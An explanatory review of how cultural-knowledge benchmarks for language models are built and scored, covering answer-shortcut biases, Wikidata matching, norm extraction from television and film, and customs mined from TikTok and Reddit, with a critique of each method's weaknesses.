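Stronger evidence comes from natural language inference, the entailment task that BART performs for the filters. Here, the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had three language models write the hypotheses, then trained classifiers to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. The classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), found that cues learned from one model's sentences carried over to other models' sentences much better than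 to human-written ones.

Those classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas a model tested zero-shot on CultureAtlas has none. The experiments therefore show that models leave strong cues in text they write on request, but not that a chatbot would use those cues without being trained to.

Similar cues turn up in tests of truthfulness. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark for recognising made-up content, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found consistent patterns in the length of its answers. People leave cues too. Researchers wrote the questions for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, yet *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree (a short series of simple rules) could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice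 version with the question hidden. In response, TruthfulQA's creators made a version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, chosen by hand and kept similar in format and length where possible (*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*).

Hiding the question is a standard way to find such shortcuts, but a model can sometimes answer correctly without the question and without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. The toolkit has three models answer from the options alone and guess the question, and it flags an item only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

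A true-or-false item has no separate question to hide, so the nearest equivalent test would be to remove the names of places and customs, train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and common words, and measure its accuracy. Fung and colleagues report no such test.

Builders can also try to make the false statements resemble the true ones. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a benchmark of statements from books, has a model falsify each true statement while keeping a professional tone, and specifies the kinds of error to introduce, such as reversing cause and effect or changing a detail. A few items in CultureAtlas are already like this, including the false statement that people in Macao consider the number four lucky, which Vicuna 13B got wrong. But a small change is more likely to produce a true statement by accident. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, used a model to write harder wrong options,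 and Balepur and colleagues found that some of these were implausible and others were also correct.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an older benchmark, dealt with accidental truths by having people check every claim. It contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who didn't know the original sentence decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, so a claim meant to be false could still get the right label if it turned out to be true. In CultureAtlas, an invented statement that passes the automatic checks is labelled "false" even if it is true.

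### Matching free text to Wikidata

A benchmark can also drop the false statements and let models write freely. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, based on an Australian website, the Cultural Atlas (unrelated to CultureAtlas). A language model wrote a right and a wrong option for each situation. When told the country, the tested models picked the right option 75.6% to 87.3% of the time, but their free-text advice matched the documented norm only 58.2% to 74.5% of the time.

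Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how models behave in open-ended use, but much of the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores looks like guessing. If a model can recall a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random between two options for the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. For Qwen 3.5 27B, an accuracy of 87.3% gives $k = 74.6\%$, almost exactly its free-text score of 74.5%. For Gemma 3 12B, the formula gives 67.4% and the free-text score is 63.2%. Llama 3.1 8B did better in free text than the formula predicts. The formula is crude, since a model can have partial knowledge of an answer, but it suggests that little of the models' knowledge was missing from their free-text answers.

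Free-text answers are harder to mark. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) marks them using Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured data. Each Wikidata entry has an identifying number that is the same in every language, so a Japanese answer that mentions 着物 and an English answer that mentions a kimono match the same entry and can be compared without translation.

MAKIEval starts with open prompts on six topics, including food and clothing, in 13 languages and for 19 countries and regions. Software then picks out the cultural entities in each answer, such as dishes or garments, and looks for them in Wikidata. The extraction is accurate, with F-scores of 91 to 95. Seven models answered each of 1,716 prompts 500 times, producing about 6 million texts. The repetition matters because a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to mention, which is what MAKIEval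 aims to measure.

Zhao and colleagues score the results on four measures. Granularity is how specific the entities are, so a named noodle dish scores higher than "noodles". Diversity is how varied the entities are, cultural specificity is how closely they belong to the culture, and consensus is how much a model's answers agree across languages. A true-or-false test measures none of these. Suppose a model mentions injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, in nearly every answer about food in Ethiopia and never mentions any other food. Its answers would be correct and it would pass a true-or-false item about injera, but it would score very low on diversity.

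Zhao and colleagues' main result is that models tended to show more cultural awareness when prompted in English. They take this as a sign that English prompts are better at activating what the models know. This seems to conflict with the finding that local-language prompts bring models' estimates of everyday norms closer to survey answers. But the two studies measure different things, so a model could name more local dishes in English and still describe local opinion better in the local language.

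Wikidata may also favour English. Between 26% and 36% of the extracted entities had no match in it. Some of these were presumably model errors, but others must be real dishes or garments that are missing from Wikidata or listed only under an English name, and MAKIEval can't easily distinguish these from ones the model invented.

### Listing what belongs to each country

Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, use Wikidata to list things that belong to each country, which they call artifacts, and then look for these artifacts in models' answers. Their collection, SCALE, covers 29 countries and seven topics: clothing, cuisine, festivals, landmarks, historical events, sportspeople and sports teams. A typical entry is lavash, a bread listed under cuisine for Armenia.

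The Wikidata step relies on the database's links between entries. An entry linked to "dish" by the relation "instance of" is classed as cuisine, for example, and anyone with a listed sport counts as a sportsperson. This takes little effort, but landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the collection, while clothing and cuisine have few entries. Entries are also most complete in English, whatever the country.

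To fill gaps, Stepanyan and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the existing list for a country and topic and asked for 30 items not on it. They ran ten rounds, adding the answers to the list each time, for up to 300 new items per country and topic. Across 29 countries and seven topics, this could produce nearly 61,000 candidates. Having three local people check each one would take about 183,000 judgements.

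Stepanyan and colleagues limited human checking by ranking each list by popularity in web searches and sending only the bottom 30% to annotators, on the theory that obscure items are the most likely to be mistaken or made up. This makes sense for invented names, which should have few search results, but it helps less when the model has put a famous item in the wrong country. They acknowledge that the unchecked 70% may contain errors.

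The check is lenient, since one "yes" from three annotators is enough to keep an item. This rule is meant to protect items about regional customs that most people in a country don't know, but it also lets mistakes through. If each annotator independently had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly accepting a bad item, about 27% of the bad items would be kept.

For nine of the countries, they also asked local people to contribute examples of clothing, food and festivals. This yielded about 200 items per topic that the other two methods had missed, even though the model had ten attempts.

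Stepanyan and colleagues then used SCALE to see which countries models bring up when nobody names one. They put five prompts on each topic to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, such as a request for dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. The score is the share of answers that mention at least one of a country's artifacts, averaged over the seven topics:

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
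| United States | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Argentina | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| China | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Japan | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Morocco | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Armenia | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A true-or-false test would miss this, because a model may know a great deal about Nigerian food and still never suggest any unless asked. Stepanyan and colleagues state that they measure this default behaviour, not the most a model could produce if asked directly.

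The large gap between the United States and everywhere else is probably real, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Scores for single topics come in steps of 0.04, which implies 25 answers per topic, so one prompt that consistently brings up a country can add 0.2 to its score. Gemini scored zero for Japanese clothing, although one prompt asked about dresses from around the world. Either no answer mentioned a kimono, or the matching missed it. GPT-4o's scores for clothing and historical events are identical for 19 countries in a row, from India to Peru, which suggests that someone copied one column over the other.

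Wikidata has more entries for some countries than for others, and countries with longer lists have more chances of a match. Nigeria's low score may therefore partly reflect a short list of Nigerian items.

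## Extracting social norms from television and film

Wikidata can list a country's dishes and festivals, but it has no entry for how a guest should decline a second helping. Such norms show mostly in behaviour, when people follow them or react when someone breaks them. Zhou and colleagues objected that text about cultures misses what people do without comment. Records of conversation ought to capture some of this.

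Such records are hard to get. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) point out in *NORMSAGE* that privacy keeps most conversations out of reach and that interesting moments are sparse in the rest. Web images are not an easy substitute, because norms are hard to isolate, label and index in visual data, according to *NormViz* (2026). It also reports that most visual benchmarks test objects such as food and clothing. Television and film offer hours of transcribed talk between bosses and employees or parents and children, and their plots often depend on someone behaving badly.

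### From five lines of dialogue to a norm

NormSAGE, published in 2023, cuts a transcript into chunks of five lines and asks GPT-3 which norms each chunk brings up. The fullest version adds either a template for wording a norm or labels for the characters' cultures to the prompt. GPT-3 takes the labels from a programme's Wikipedia summary. For *Outsourced*, an American comedy about a salesman who goes to India to train his replacement, it produces "Todd Anderson: American" and "Puro: Indian".

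GPT-3 then checks its own candidates. The correctness check asks whether the sentence is a correct or acceptable social norm, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$C = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

NormSAGE drops the candidate if $C$ is below 0.7. The grounding check asks whether the dialogue entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it:

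$$G = \frac{P(\text{entails}) + P(\text{contradicts})}{P(\text{entails}) + P(\text{contradicts}) + P(\text{irrelevant})}$$

The threshold here is 0.6. Because the top line includes contradiction, a scene in which someone breaks a norm counts as much as one in which everyone follows it. The last step discards any norm whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to that of a stored norm.

One published example comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family. Dave tells Mr Khan that something is definitely booked. Mr Khan asks whether Dave knows who he is, lists his titles and demands the proper manager, who turns out to be Dave. The norm paired with this scene is "It's important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak." The probabilities below are invented for illustration. If GPT-3 gives "yes" a probability of 0.76 and "no" 0.04, $C$ is 0.95 and the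 norm passes. If the grounding probabilities are 0.05 for entails, 0.70 for contradicts and 0.15 for irrelevant, $G$ is $0.75/0.90$, or 0.83, so the norm passes this check too. It then enters the collection unless a near-identical sentence is already there.

Nobody in the scene states this norm. The dialogue prompts GPT-3 to produce it from what it learned in pre-training, so the method is partly synthetic generation rather than just extraction. Like most of the norms collected, it also isn't particularly Pakistani or British. Of the 20,500 norms that Fung and colleagues collected, 1,250 (about 6%) are specific to a culture.

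Having GPT-3 check its own work also has a drawback. On 100 norms, half of which crowd workers had labelled incorrect, GPT-3's correctness check was right 81% of the time, compared with 82% for T0pp, a model one-sixteenth the size. T0pp was also better at ranking the norms. Given one correct and one incorrect norm, it would score the correct one higher in 92.0% of cases, against 85.3% for GPT-3. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to accept its own phrasing as correct.

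### How people judged the norms

For 100 stretches of English dialogue, crowd workers compared norms from NormSAGE with norms from other methods and marked the best ones. They could mark more than one.

| Method | Norms judged best |
|---|---|
| NormSAGE, with added structure | 70.4% |
| NormSAGE, basic version | 51.3% |
| GPT-3 without checks or added structure | 25.5% |
| Closest match from the Moral Integrity Corpus | 7.1% |
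| Closest match from Social Chemistry 101 | 6.2% |

The last two methods look up an existing norm in a collection that people wrote, based largely on Reddit posts, so their norms were likely to fit a sitcom scene less well than a sentence composed for it. The comparison with plain GPT-3 is more informative, and suggests that the checks and the structure help a good deal. But workers who mark a norm as best for a scene are mostly judging its fit and wording. They also rated correctness, and the fullest version averaged 4.6 out of 5, though a high score isn't hard to achieve for a norm about listening to others.

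Fung and colleagues also tested the culture-specific norms. They used an entailment model to find pairs of norms from different cultures that contradicted each other, and picked ten pairs at random for each of four comparisons. They hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. Accuracy averaged 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 91% for Western and Muslim norms, 82% for American and Indian, 74% for American and Taiwanese, and 73% for African American and white American.

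These figures are weaker evidence than they look. One pair contrasts a culture where the bride and groom commonly don't meet until the wedding day with one where they normally meet beforehand. Anyone who has heard the stereotype can tell which is meant to be Pakistani and which British, whether or not it describes Pakistani weddings today. Pairing norms that contradict each other also makes the task easier, because it leaves out norms the two cultures share.

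### Whose culture is on screen

The sources of NormSAGE, grouped by the people they portray, are these:

| Source | People portrayed | Dialogue turns |
|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory*, *Friends*, *How I Met Your Mother*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *Castle* | Americans in California, New York and Seattle | 17,361 |
| *Never Have I Ever* | An Indian girl growing up in the United States | 5,637 |
| *Black-ish* | An African American family | 5,103 |
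| *Fresh Off the Boat* | A Taiwanese family in the United States | 4,129 |
| *Citizen Khan* | A Pakistani family in Britain | 3,198 |
| *Outsourced* | An American salesman in India | 123 |
| *American Factory* (a documentary) and recorded negotiations | Chinese and American people doing business | 2,896 |
| Text messages, phone calls and online videos | Chinese speakers | 102,000 |

All the scripted programmes are American or British productions. Only *Outsourced* is set mainly in Asia. Its 123 turns make about 25 chunks, yet they are the source for the comparison of American and Indian norms. One norm from the film is that polite Indian hosts always offer guests food and drink, even if the guests decline. Plenty of Indians would agree, but the scene comes from a film about an American's bewilderment in India, and its audience would have found the hosts' behaviour funny only if it differed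 from what they were used to.

The Chinese material, by contrast, is mostly unscripted, and it makes up nearly three-quarters of all turns. Some of the text messages came from paid volunteers, so private conversation can be collected, but doing so is slow and expensive. Raters found the norms from Chinese conversations as correct as those from English ones but 9.5% less insightful. Fung and colleagues attribute this gap to the more creative writing in films and shows.

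### Clips that local annotators corrected

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a benchmark with right and wrong answers. It uses four American shows (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office* and *Suits*) and four Chinese-made shows with similar settings (*iPartment*, *Home with Kids*, *Amazing Night* and *The Best Partner*). For each show, the researchers downloaded five to seven clips of two to three minutes from YouTube and cut them into 15-second pieces. Uploaders usually pick memorable moments, so the sample probably contains more conflict and embarrassment than whole episodes would.

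In a pilot, asking people to write norms from scratch took too long and produced answers that varied too much. Varimalla and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Pro draft each annotation: the norm, its category (such as greeting or apology), whether the characters followed it, and the verbal and nonverbal evidence. Three annotators from the relevant country then corrected every draft. Correcting drafts can fix a wrong norm but rarely adds one that Gemini overlooked, and the researchers acknowledge that the drafts may have anchored the annotators.

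The annotators changed 18% to 26% of the fields for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese shows. Varimalla and colleagues take this as a warning against fully automatic extraction for cultures with less training data. The warning is sensible, but a lack of cultural knowledge can't explain the whole difference. The annotators changed the description of the setting in 57% of Chinese drafts and 5% of American ones, and recognising a setting such as an office takes little knowledge of customs. Gemini may have followed Mandarin video less well, or the three Chinese annotators may have been more inclined to make edits. We can't tell from a study with only three annotators per country, all aged 25 to 29.

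The final benchmark has 273 American and 269 Chinese items. It keeps items on which all three annotators agreed, or on which two extra judges helped settle a two-to-one split. The three annotators were unanimous on 54.0% of the original American items but only 14.2% of the original Chinese ones, so at most 71 of the final Chinese items could have been unanimous, and the rest needed the extra judges.

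A model receives a clip, its transcript and a norm, and decides whether the characters kept or broke the norm. The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two answers. In a second task, the model also gives evidence for its decision. If the decision is correct, GPT-5 scores the evidence from 1 to 5 against the annotators' evidence. The models tested were small open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

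| Model | F1, US | F1, China | Verbal, US | Verbal, China | Nonverbal, US | Nonverbal, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 39.0 | 45.3 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.8 | 64.9 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| InternVL3 | 57.7 | 37.5 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 2.93 | 3.06 | 2.20 | 2.61 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.5 | 61.4 | 2.99 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 2.31 |
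| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4 | 43.3 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 69.4 | 58.8 | 2.86 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 2.29 |

A program that always answers "kept" provides a baseline for the F1 scores. Characters keep the norm in 63.7% of the American items and 82.9% of the Chinese ones. If $p$ is the share of kept norms, the program's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ for "kept" and zero for the other answer, so its macro F1 is 38.9 for the United States and 45.3 for China. LLaVA-Next-Video scored almost exactly this on both, so it probably gave the same answer nearly every time. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored below the baseline on the Chinese items.

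Raw F1 scores aren't comparable across countries when the mix of answers differs, so Varimalla and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for the show, the type of norm and the difficulty of each item. The odds of a correct decision were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones when characters followed the norm. There was no clear difference when characters broke it, though only about 46 Chinese items show a norm being broken.

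The evidence scores differ little between the two countries and more between verbal and nonverbal evidence. Averaged over the seven models, verbal evidence scores 2.84 for both countries, and nonverbal evidence scores 2.19 for the United States and 2.29 for China. On the grading scale, 1 and 2 mean that a model missed the relevant cues, 3 that it found them without interpreting them, and 4 and 5 that it interpreted them as a local would. The nonverbal scores, a little above 2, suggest that the models often failed to see the gesture, which is a problem with vision more than with culture.

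InternVL3.5 was also tested with parts of the input missing. On American clips, it scored 69.4 from the transcript alone and 71.5 with the video added, so the transcript is enough to solve much of the American half. On Chinese clips, it scored 42.5 from the transcript, 61.5 from the video, and 56.4 from both. Varimalla and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: worse speech recognition for Mandarin, and a Chinese style of communication that leaves more unsaid. Worse speech recognition may be enough on its own, since a garbled transcript would also explain why adding it to the video lowered the score.

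### Norms from film plots

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) used plot summaries instead of dialogue. The summaries came from English Wikipedia and covered 20 films each from the United States, China, India and Iran. Three people with a background in the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of the form "It is rude to curse at people". GPT-4o wrote five rules per plot from a prompt that didn't mention a country, and five more when asked to answer as someone from the film's country. Other people from the same cultures then rated all the rules.

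GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones. The only significant gap was for China, where the human rules scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. But GPT-4o's rules were less specific to the culture, so part of its accuracy probably comes from writing rules that hold nearly everywhere. Naming the country in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity.

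People's own rules were also more stereotypical. Specificity and stereotyping had a correlation of 0.46, so filtering stereotypes out of a benchmark will tend to remove its distinctive items too.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate how accurate rules were, once with no country in the prompt and once as a person from each country. They collected 30 answers per rule and measured the distance between the two sets of answers, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

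$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Identical sets give 0. The average was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. GPT-4o's default answers are therefore closest to the ones it gives when playing an American. Both sides of the comparison come from GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how close it is to actual Americans or Chinese people.

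For some rules, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with people's answers. Chinese raters agreed moderately that it is bad to work all the time, but GPT-4o, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. This prediction reflected a stereotype, although GPT-4o had avoided stereotypes when writing rules.

Plot summaries limit what such a study can find. The typical summary has about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for major events such as murders and marriages but not for everyday details such as table manners. Raters of Iranian norms saw rules saying that it is admirable to face criminals alone and tragic to kill someone in self-defence. One Chinese rule was that it is inappropriate to shut down a college. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that films may favour unusual events and that Western editors may have written the summaries. All the raters lived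 in the United States or Canada, including those who judged Chinese, Indian and Iranian norms.

### Fiction as evidence

Varimalla and colleagues defend their choice of source by citing sociological research that they read as showing that scripted television strongly reflects real expectations. Some of that research, by Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree, is about television's influence on how viewers see the world, and *Implications of genre-specific cultivation effects* cites it for that point. It belongs to cultivation theory, which holds that television gives viewers a distorted picture of violence and risk, according to WSU Pressbooks' *Issues in Mass Media Research*. Television and expectations may well be linked, but this research concerns television's effect on viewers. A show can shape what viewers believe about other people while misrepresenting how those people behave.

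*Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation* (Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell, 2021) makes the more modest claim that popular Bollywood films reflect social norms "in some form or shape". This is plausible, but it doesn't justify treating any particular scene as evidence of a norm.

In *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2024) searched the English subtitles of 5,435 Hollywood and Bollywood films for words such as "ashamed" and "proud". This is a cleverer way of finding norms in scripts, because the characters themselves point out what is disgraceful or admirable. The researchers then used GPT-4 to identify the reason for the shame or pride. The Bollywood films had 5,409 passages about shame and the Hollywood films had 1,221, although the numbers of films were nearly equal. Shame was mostly about oneself in Hollywood films and about somebody else in Bollywood films.

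Rai and colleagues note that these patterns match what psychologists have found about the two countries, which supports using film for broad contrasts. Extracting single norms is riskier, because a film may show an attitude in order to condemn it. For example, one reason for shame in the Bollywood films was giving birth to a girl, but a character who shames a mother for this may be the villain. A viewer would learn this by watching to the end, but short excerpts may not show it. Rai and colleagues' passages and NormSAGE's chunks are about five lines long, and a clip in VideoNorms lasts 15 seconds.

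Genre can also lead films to show the opposite of a society's norms. *Identifying social norm violation in movie plots* (2023) describes broken norms as a well-known source of humour and collects 6,806 embarrassing situations from film plots. Varimalla and colleagues included comedies partly because they wanted violations. *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys* (2024) cites research finding that Asian romance films often challenge obedience to authority. Software that took the couple's behaviour in such a film as the norm would learn the opposite of what their parents expect. Labelling each norm as kept or broken avoids this only if the labeller already knows the norm.

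Television and film can portray the same country differently. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) quotes figures showing that women are 27.8% of the legislators in American prime-time television but 4.5% of those in family films. Rai and colleagues, who pooled three decades of films, warn that some of the norms may have faded since and that films exaggerate weddings and crime.

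Foreign sales may also distort how films portray social norms. Bollywood reaches more than 90 countries, according to Khadilkar and colleagues. A film for that market has to make sense to people who don't know the local customs, which could lead writers to emphasise the famous ones and drop the rest. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, since neither NormSAGE nor VideoNorms separates programmes made for export from those made for viewers at home.

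The newer benchmark *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) uses films without assuming that they depict anybody's norms. It gives models the subtitles of 1,012 films and, among other tasks, has them predict the age rating each film received in ten countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Sweden. The correct answer is the rating that a real institution gave the film, so the story doesn't have to be realistic. Only international films qualify, because each needs subtitles in six languages and a rating in all ten countries. An age rating also reflects only what a country's film raters consider suitable for children, which is a small part of what NormSAGE and VideoNorms are meant to capture.

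## Extracting customs from social media

Social media users, unlike film characters, are real people describing customs they have encountered themselves. When they contradict one another, benchmark builders can see that a custom is disputed. But users also post jokes, exaggerations and complaints, and the search terms builders choose affect how many of each they collect.

### Questions that begin with "why"

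In *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) searched Reddit and Twitter for statements about five nationalities (American, Chinese, French, German and Indian) and five religious groups (counting atheists as one). They put each group's name into templates such as "Why are ...", "Why don't ..." and "... are so". The idea is that a question reveals what the asker already believes, so someone who asks why Germans dislike small talk assumes that they do. Earlier projects had collected such questions from search engines' autocomplete suggestions, but search companies may filter suggestions on sensitive topics. Searching the platforms directly avoided any such filtering, so it also let in material that the filters would have blocked.

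The search found 11,259 sentences. Software turned the questions into statements, grouped those with similar content and split each one into a subject, a verb and an object. Only 610 groups had more than one sentence, and 6,993 sentences were not grouped with any other. The finished collection has 4,722 entries, from 1,071 about Americans down to 43 about Jews.

Many entries are complaints. A sentiment classifier labelled 51.0% of the entries about atheists and 49.3% of those about the French as negative. Entries about Germans had the largest positive share, at 9.5%. The words most typical of the French entries include both "croissants" and "elitist". Deshpande and colleagues treat cultural knowledge and stereotypes as interchangeable, and acknowledge that the collection doesn't separate true entries from stigmatising ones.

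Three students rated 100 entries. They judged 59.2% of the entries from groups to be coherent, complete and on topic, against 44.0% of those from single sentences, so repetition helps. But the entries from groups still averaged only 1.56 on a scale of belief from 0 to 4. Raters for CANDLE found 18% of StereoKG's statements offensive, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of proper filtering. The templates probably contributed too, because questions that begin "Why are the French so" are seldom complimentary.

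A test made from such a collection can count prejudiced answers as correct. Deshpande and colleagues hid a word in each of 100 sentences and marked a model right if the word was among its top five guesses. One sentence said that Chinese toilets are dirty, with "dirty" as the hidden word. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 37%, and 48% after further training on the sentences used to build the collection the test came from. The researchers describe the gain as greater cultural awareness, but on items like the one about toilets, a model is marked right for repeating an insult.

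### From TikTok comments to descriptors

To find people's accounts of their own experience, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments for *CultureBank*. They date from May 2019 to August 2023 and all appeared under the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock.

A small classifier first picks out the comments related to culture. Three student researchers labelled 280 comments to train it and were told to keep anything even slightly relevant, such as "we also do the same". It classified 79% of 100 test comments correctly. It missed 22% of the cultural ones, and 31% of those it kept weren't cultural. It kept 400,000 TikTok comments, so at that 31% rate about 124,000 of them were irrelevant.

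Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, then fills in a form using each comment and the description of the video. Instead of CANDLE's single sentence, the form has separate fields for the cultural group, the setting, who does what to whom, how the other person responds, and the purpose. The model can enter any group, including "Californian" and "people from cold weather". In human checks of 240 examples, its accuracy across the fields was 82%. If each field had an independent 82% chance of being right, a form with four fields filled in would be entirely right only 45% of the time ($0.82^4$). Mistakes probably cluster in the same comments, so the real share should be higher.

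The next step clusters comments that describe the same custom. This is much like what CANDLE does with sentences, except that it groups similar cultural groups first and then similar behaviours within each. Shi and colleagues discard clusters with fewer than five comments so one traveller's odd experience doesn't count as a custom, though this disadvantages little-discussed cultures. The clusters matched 93% of one researcher's hand-made ones. Their silhouette score was only 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values near 0 mean that neighbouring clusters overlap.

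Clustering can also put "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people do not tip" in different places, which would hide a disagreement. An optional step therefore rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips a marker attached to each comment. "Japanese people do not tip" with a marker of 1 becomes "Japanese people tip" with a marker of 0. The agreement score of a cluster with $n$ comments is the average of the markers $a_i$, rounded to one decimal place:

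$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

If four out of five commenters say that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, the score is 0.8, but this is a rough figure because there are so few comments. If 70% of all possible commenters agreed, the standard error for a sample of five would be $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 5} \approx 0.20$, so a score of 0.6 or 1.0 would not be unusual.

Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, summarizes each cluster in a "cultural descriptor". It was trained for this task on 1,000 summaries written by GPT-4, and human raters scored its summaries at 89.7% for fidelity to the comments. When comments conflict, the model is instructed to include only the dominant opinion, so the minority view is recorded only as a number, without the reasons people gave for it.

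The last step is content moderation. An automatic tool flags text that scores above 0.2 for toxicity, insults, threats and the like. Researchers use a second classifier and a list of keywords to look for subtler problems, then review all the flagged text and decide what to remove.

Shi and colleagues repeated the process on Reddit. Few people use hashtags there, so the researchers also searched for keywords and trained a new classifier on 1,000 comments that GPT-4 had labelled.

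| | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments at the start | 720,000 | 7 million |
| Comments classed as cultural | 400,000 | 2.6 million (528,000 used) |
| Clusters | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Final descriptors | 11,754 | 11,236 |
| Cultural groups | 730 | 1,850 |
| Rated meaningful | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Rated traceable | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Rated well formatted | 98.5% | 95.5% |

The last three rows are human ratings. For TikTok, four researchers rated a sample of 200 descriptors. A descriptor counts as meaningful if it gives some detail. For example, saying that Americans experience culture shock abroad is too generic, but saying that they notice different units of measurement is specific enough.

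The researchers rated traceability instead of truth because the descriptors rest on self-reports and the raters might not belong to the group described. Raters searched the internet and called a descriptor traceable if they found enough related information. The term is accurate, but the check is weak because a popular misconception can easily pass and a real custom that nobody else has written about will fail. The researchers used TikTok to find customs that Wikipedia and online articles miss, yet raters could trace 93% of the descriptors with a web search. Much of the collection may therefore have been available elsewhere, although some of what the raters found could have been other social media posts.

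### One custom, from comment to score

Shi and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with tipping in Japan. In a sample comment, a traveller leaves a tip to say thank you and the owner gives it back. The form records Japan as the cultural group, customers as the actors, service staff as the recipients, gratitude as the goal and "attempt to tip" as the behaviour. The marker is 0 because tipping isn't the norm there.

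After the clustering and summarising steps, GPT-3.5 turns the fields into a paragraph. It is instructed to express a low agreement score with phrases such as "highly controversial". The published paragraph states that in Japan it is "customary for customers to attempt to tip", although this is rude or unnecessary, and that the practice is highly controversial. The paragraph keeps most of the facts about tipping but presents a mistake made by foreigners as a Japanese custom.

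A model then generates a situation in which the custom matters. Here the scenario is travel advice, the client is a generous American planning a first trip to Japan, and the question is how to handle tipping without causing a misunderstanding. GPT-4 checks that each question is relevant to the descriptor and refers to it only indirectly, and sends back any that fail for revision. The tipping question asks about tipping directly, so the check for indirectness evidently lets some direct questions through. In a sample of 50 questions, people found that 86% matched their descriptor.

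The model under test receives only the question. GPT-4 then judges whether the model's reply entails the descriptor, and the entailment score is the probability that GPT-4 assigns to "Yes". A reply that tells the American not to tip would be good advice, but it doesn't entail that customers customarily try to tip, so a strict judge could give it a low score.

The paper also has a better version of the same descriptor, in which tipping is uncommon and staff often decline it. In the accompanying question, a backpacker wants to know what subtle gesture means "thank you" in a Japanese restaurant. A small bow and a few words of thanks would be a sensible answer, but it can't entail the descriptor because it doesn't mention tipping. Replies are therefore scored on whether they bring up the fact in the descriptor, which isn't quite the same as giving culturally appropriate advice.

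### Scores by support

Shi and colleagues held back 1,169 TikTok descriptors for testing and divided them by support: more than 50 comments (70 descriptors), 20 to 50 (175), and 20 or fewer (924). These are some of the entailment scores from 2024, for models that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Model | All | High support | Middle | Low support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 61.2 |
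| Llama 2 70B | 65.1 | 74.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.9 | 73.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
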